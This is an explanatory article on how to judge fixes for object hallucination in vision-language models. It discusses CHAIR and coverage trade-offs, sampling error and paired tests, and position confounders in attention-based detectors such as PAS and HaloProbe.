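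Showing the checker only the part of the picture where the object is supposed to be could weaken a shared bias. For example, a crop of the table's edge contains no plate to suggest a fork. But context also helps models recognise real objects, so the checker might reject more forks that are there.

An object detector is less exposed to the language prior because it doesn't generate text. But it can learn from its training pictures which objects tend to appear together, and it may not cover the categories that matter in a new domain. The invented figures below show what can happen when a checker processes 1,000 mentions, first for familiar photographs and then for an unfamiliar kind of image.

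| | Familiar images | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of absent objects | 100 | 300 |
| Share of these that the checker rejects | 70% | 40% |
| Share of present objects that it rejects | 5% | 20% |
| False mentions deleted | 70 | 120 |
| True mentions deleted | 45 | 140 |
| Remaining mentions that are false | 3% | 24% |

In the new domain, the checker deletes more true mentions than false ones. The error rate still falls from 30% to 24%, so a metric like CHAIR would show an improvement. A developer would need human labels to notice the problem, as with the two AI judges that disagreed about satellite images. A few hundred labelled mentions from the new domain would be enough for a rough estimate of both rejection rates before the checker deletes anything.

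## Judging whether a fix worked

A lower hallucination rate doesn't prove that a correction made the model rely more on the picture. The model may just name fewer objects or answer "no" more often, or the difference may be due to chance. A developer can rule out most of these explanations by running the original and corrected models on the same images, in this order:

1. Fix the request, the length limit and the decoding method for both models.
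2. Report CHAIR together with the share of present objects that the captions name.
3. On yes-or-no questions, report the share of "yes" answers and the error rates for present and absent objects.
4. Compare errors on common object pairs with errors on rare ones.
5. Repeat the test on incongruous scenes like ORIC's, and on labelled images from the domain where people will use the model.
6. Check general ability on questions that have nothing to do with hallucination.

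Published figures rarely satisfy even the first step. *ONLY* (2025) reports CHAIR for captions of at most 64 and 128 tokens, while *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) allows 512. LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 88 tokens under the 512-token limit, so a limit of 64 would cut off the end of many captions, where hallucinations are most common. Papers on eleven correction methods used different judges and scoring rules, so Cui and colleagues consider the published scores not directly comparable and reran all eleven methods. For corrections applied during generation, the baseline should be greedy decoding, since Bendre and colleagues found that greedy decoding alone could account for the apparent gains of contrastive decoding.

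### Fewer errors or fewer mentions

Suppose 500 photographs contain 2,400 labelled objects. The original model's captions mention 2,000 objects, 200 of which are not in the photographs, and no caption mentions more than one absent object. The table compares three hypothetical fixes that each halve CHAIR_S.

| | Original | Names half as many objects | Leaves out doubtful objects | Detects absence better |
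|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Absent objects mentioned | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CHAIR_S | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CHAIR_I | 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Present objects named | 75% | 38% | 54% | 75% |

CHAIR_I stays the same for the model that names half as many objects, because a tenth of its mentions are still false. It falls for the model that leaves out doubtful objects, because those are absent from the image more often than the rest. Only coverage, in the last row, shows that both models achieved their lower error rate by leaving out objects that were there.

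Fazli and colleagues measured coverage for six corrections that work during generation. VCD and M3ID are forms of contrastive decoding. AGLA and CAAC adjust how much weight the model gives to parts of the image, and CEI and AFTER change its internal vectors. Each cell gives CHAIR_S, then the percentage of present objects named.

| Correction | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
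| None (greedy) | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 | 33.0 / 64.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 | 42.6 / 69.9 |
| M3ID | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 | 40.8 / 65.2 |
| AGLA | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 | 29.6 / 59.4 |
| CAAC | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 | 30.0 / 64.8 |
| CEI | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 | 30.6 / 64.5 |
| AFTER | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 | 25.8 / 62.9 |

VCD and M3ID raised CHAIR_S for all three models. Most of the corrections that lowered it also lowered coverage, and Fazli and colleagues conclude that the models often just mention fewer objects to avoid errors. Their evidence is mixed. The correlation of 0.73 between CHAIR_S and coverage comes from only seven points, all for LLaVA-NeXT. For InstructBLIP with AFTER, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 15.9% to 7.6%. Combined with the coverage figures, this implies that the model mentioned about 60% fewer absent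 objects and only 8% fewer present ones, so it did more than shorten its captions. It may still have dropped the mentions it was least confident in. One could test this by cutting the original model's captions to the same coverage, as Lee did for preference-trained models, and comparing the error rates again.

### Yes-or-no answers and object pairs

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can hide a similar trade-off. In CONCOR, Chen and colleagues report that SID raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.7% and AvisC raised it to 84.5%. But SID also increased false reports of absent objects from 8.1% to 8.9%, while AvisC reduced them to 7.0%. SID made up for this by recognising more of the objects that were present. AvisC is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly wants fewer false reports.

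Results on captions don't predict results on questions. The method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* reduced the share of responses that mentioned an object not in the image by 12.9 percentage points, but the treated model scored below the original on POPE's yes-or-no questions.

To tell whether a fix weakened co-occurrence bias in particular, the developer can compare r(fork | plate) with r(fork | no plate), which were 25% and 10% in the earlier example. Coverage and the share of "yes" answers don't show this. If a fix lowers the two rates to 12.5% and 5%, the model is still two and a half times as likely to falsely report a fork when there is a plate, and it has only become less likely to mention forks overall. If the rates change to 12% and 10%, the plate has lost most of its influence. The developer should also check that the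 model still reports forks that are present.

### Sampling error

Another 500 photographs would give a somewhat different rate even if nothing about the model had changed. For a rate p measured on n independent images, the standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n].

With p = 20% and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side, or ±3.5 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be from 16.5% to 23.5%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

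Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, and Fazli and colleagues each asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe a different sample of 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail, using the same prompt and greedy decoding. The first team measured a CHAIR_S of 51.6% and the second 46.6%. Sampling error alone could explain this five-point gap, and many published gains are no larger. A method tested on the second sample and compared with a baseline from the first would seem to help even if it did nothing.

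Using the same images for both models removes most of this problem, because a cluttered kitchen is hard for both. Suppose a fix lowers CHAIR_S from 20% to 16% on 500 images. If the two rates came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be 4 ± 4.8 points, which includes zero. With the same images, the developer can count b, the captions that went from faulty to correct, and c, those that went from correct to faulty. McNemar's test uses only these:

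z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If the model were no better, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. With b = 30 and c = 10, z = 20/√40 ≈ 3.2, which is good evidence of an improvement. With b = 80 and c = 60, the rate also falls by 4 points, but z is only 20/√140 ≈ 1.7. That fix changes many captions in both directions and may have no real benefit.

A paired test can detect a change that would be missed by treating the two accuracies as separate samples. In CONCOR, VCD corrected 62 of 2,000 answers but made 100 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell by 1.9 points. With separate samples, the margin of error would be 2.8 points, and the fall could be chance. The paired test gives z = (62 − 100)/√162 ≈ −3.0, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

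### Hidden confounders

A difference can be far too large to be due to chance and still not have the cause a researcher assumes. This has happened with attention, which several methods use to detect or correct hallucinations. At each layer of the language model, attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much each earlier token contributes to the vector for the current one. If a model names a fork because of a learned association rather than the image, we would expect it to give the image little weight at that word. Averages over all words do show lower image attention for hallucinated objects than for correct ones.

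Zohrabi and colleagues found that this difference depends on where the words are in the caption. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. An example with made-up numbers shows how the average can mislead.

| | Correct objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 800 words, attention 0.30 | 20 words, attention 0.32 |
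| Late in the caption | 200 words, attention 0.10 | 80 words, attention 0.12 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.16 |

In 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated objects got as much image attention as correct ones, or more, at most positions in the caption. Their average was still lower, because most of them appeared late in the caption, where objects get less image attention. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

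A model also attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it, and it repeats correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

Their own detector, HaloProbe, treats these influences separately. One classifier estimates the probability f that an object is correct from internal signals such as the attention of individual parts of each layer. Its training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated objects for each combination of position and repetition, so it can't use either as a shortcut. A smaller classifier estimates the probability g from position and repetition alone. Bayes' rule combines them:

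p = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)].

If f = 0.4, an object early in the caption with g = 0.9 has p ≈ 0.86, and an object late in the caption with g = 0.5 has p = 0.4.

HaloProbe labelled 90% of objects correctly on LLaVA-1.5, but calling every object correct would score over 84%. HaloProbe also depends heavily on position and repetition. When the researchers used it to correct captions, CHAIR_S averaged 19.4% over three settings. This rose to 22.0% without the detailed attention signals and to 36.1% without position and repetition. These two features are informative as long as captions keep their usual order, but g would be wrong for a model that mentions objects in a different order.

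### Whether the criticism applies to the Prelim Attention Score

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, look at attention to text instead of the image. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention that an object word gives to the words the model has already written:

PAS(k) = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j A_h(k, j),

where k is the object word, j runs over all earlier words of the output, and A_h is the attention weight in head h, one of H parallel parts of the model's first layer. A high score is supposed to mean that the model inferred the object from its own text. The score needs no training and no second run. As Clark (2026), in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, reports, Los Alamos National Laboratory presented it in June 2026 as a real-time monitor that could eventually support checks in medical imaging and remote sensing.

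This definition makes position a likely confounder, because later words have more earlier words to attend to. Suppose the picture and the request take up 600 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The score is 10/610 ≈ 2% after 10 tokens of output and 100/700 ≈ 14% after 100, although the model gives image tokens the same weight as output tokens in both cases.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well PAS separates hallucinated from correct objects. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated object scores higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%. PAS reached 84.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO. In the same layer, attention to the image, the request or even the marker that opens the input, which has no content, did almost as well, at 84.1%, 83.9% and 83.1%. The paper attributes this to the attention weights having to add up to 1. Similar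 results would also be expected if all four scores mostly tracked position.

A direct test supports that reading. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared PAS with a detector that uses only an object's position in the caption, not the picture or the words.

| Detector (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
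|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 84.0% | 77.1% | 81.2% |
| Position | 83.4% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Position divided by caption length | 84.7% | 74.2% | 80.5% |

The researchers then deleted the sentences before an object in the caption, which lowered the object's PAS. When they instead replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed the same information but kept the object late in the caption, the score hardly changed. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute about 98% of the fall to position. PAS detected this model's hallucinations about as well when a blank grey image replaced the photograph. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, so that hallucinations came earlier, PAS did little better than chance.

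The criticism therefore applies to PAS, at least for the LLaVA models. For Qwen3-VL, PAS beat position by about three points, so it may contain some information beyond position. Dependence on position matters for co-occurrence errors because they can come early. If a model opens with "A plate, a knife and a fork", the score for "fork" will probably be low because so little text precedes it.

The PAS paper also shows why independent comparisons are useful. It reports an AUROC of 64.1% for a rival detector, GLSim, on MSCOCO with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chen and colleagues measured 83.5% for GLSim with the same model and dataset, about level with PAS.

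### Which gains survive

The table by Fazli and colleagues covers only older models. *HALMES* (2026) reports results for VCD and M3ID on two models from 2025, with random sampling as the baseline. Each cell again gives CHAIR_S and coverage in per cent.

| Correction | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (sampling) | 33.6 / 51.2 | 43.2 / 66.9 |
| VCD | 35.4 / 52.0 | 44.0 / 68.2 |
| M3ID | 35.8 / 51.0 | 37.8 / 67.9 |

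Only M3ID on InternVL3.5 lowered CHAIR_S, and it didn't lose coverage. But with the usual 500 images, a drop of 5.4 points is within the margin of error for separate samples. On AMBER, another caption test, the same combination raised the hallucination rate from 34.3% to 38.0%.

HaloProbe has the most promising results on recent models. It flagged doubtful objects in greedy captions, and GPT-5 then edited them out. CHAIR_S fell from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5, far more than sampling error could explain. The F1 of the captions rose from 74.5% to 75.7% for InternVL3.5 and stayed at 74.6% for Qwen3-VL. Since a larger share of the objects in Qwen3-VL's captions was correct, the unchanged F1 implies that the captions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects actually in the images. Both HaloProbe's training and these tests used MSCOCO photographs, so the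 results don't show how it would perform in a new domain.

Zohrabi and colleagues took most of the results for competing methods from other papers, which had used different random samples. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, HaloProbe's CHAIR_S was 17.6%, compared with 25.0% for the best earlier method. With 500 images each, the margin of error for that difference is about 5 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain HaloProbe's lead, but differences in setup might.

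To test general ability, Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image. None of the six corrections improved the overall score for all three models, and accuracy on fine details fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and correction. That pattern is more convincing than any single change, because each category has only 250 questions, which gives a margin of error of almost 6 points at 30% accuracy. The uncorrected models scored just 32% to 34% overall, where guessing would give 25%. They had little ability for the test to measure, so a model from 2026 would be a better subject.

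Corrections that reduce hallucination in descriptions may not reduce it in other tasks. *VOPE* (2025) tested corrections on tasks that call for imagining things beyond the picture, such as writing a story about it. In these tasks, an invented object counts as a hallucination only if the model later affirms that it is in the picture. Some corrections reduced hallucination in factual descriptions of LLaVA-1.5's test images, but none did in the imaginative tasks.

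There is even less evidence about new domains, because these comparisons mainly use everyday photographs. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) found that specialised models such as CheXagent did very well on chest X-rays, which they had mainly trained on, but that medical models were often much less accurate on a test that mixed several types of scan. A correction tuned on one kind of image could have the same weakness.

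A developer will therefore usually have to label some images from the new domain. With 100 labeled images and a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points. That is enough to notice a fix that fails badly, but not to confirm a gain of a few points.
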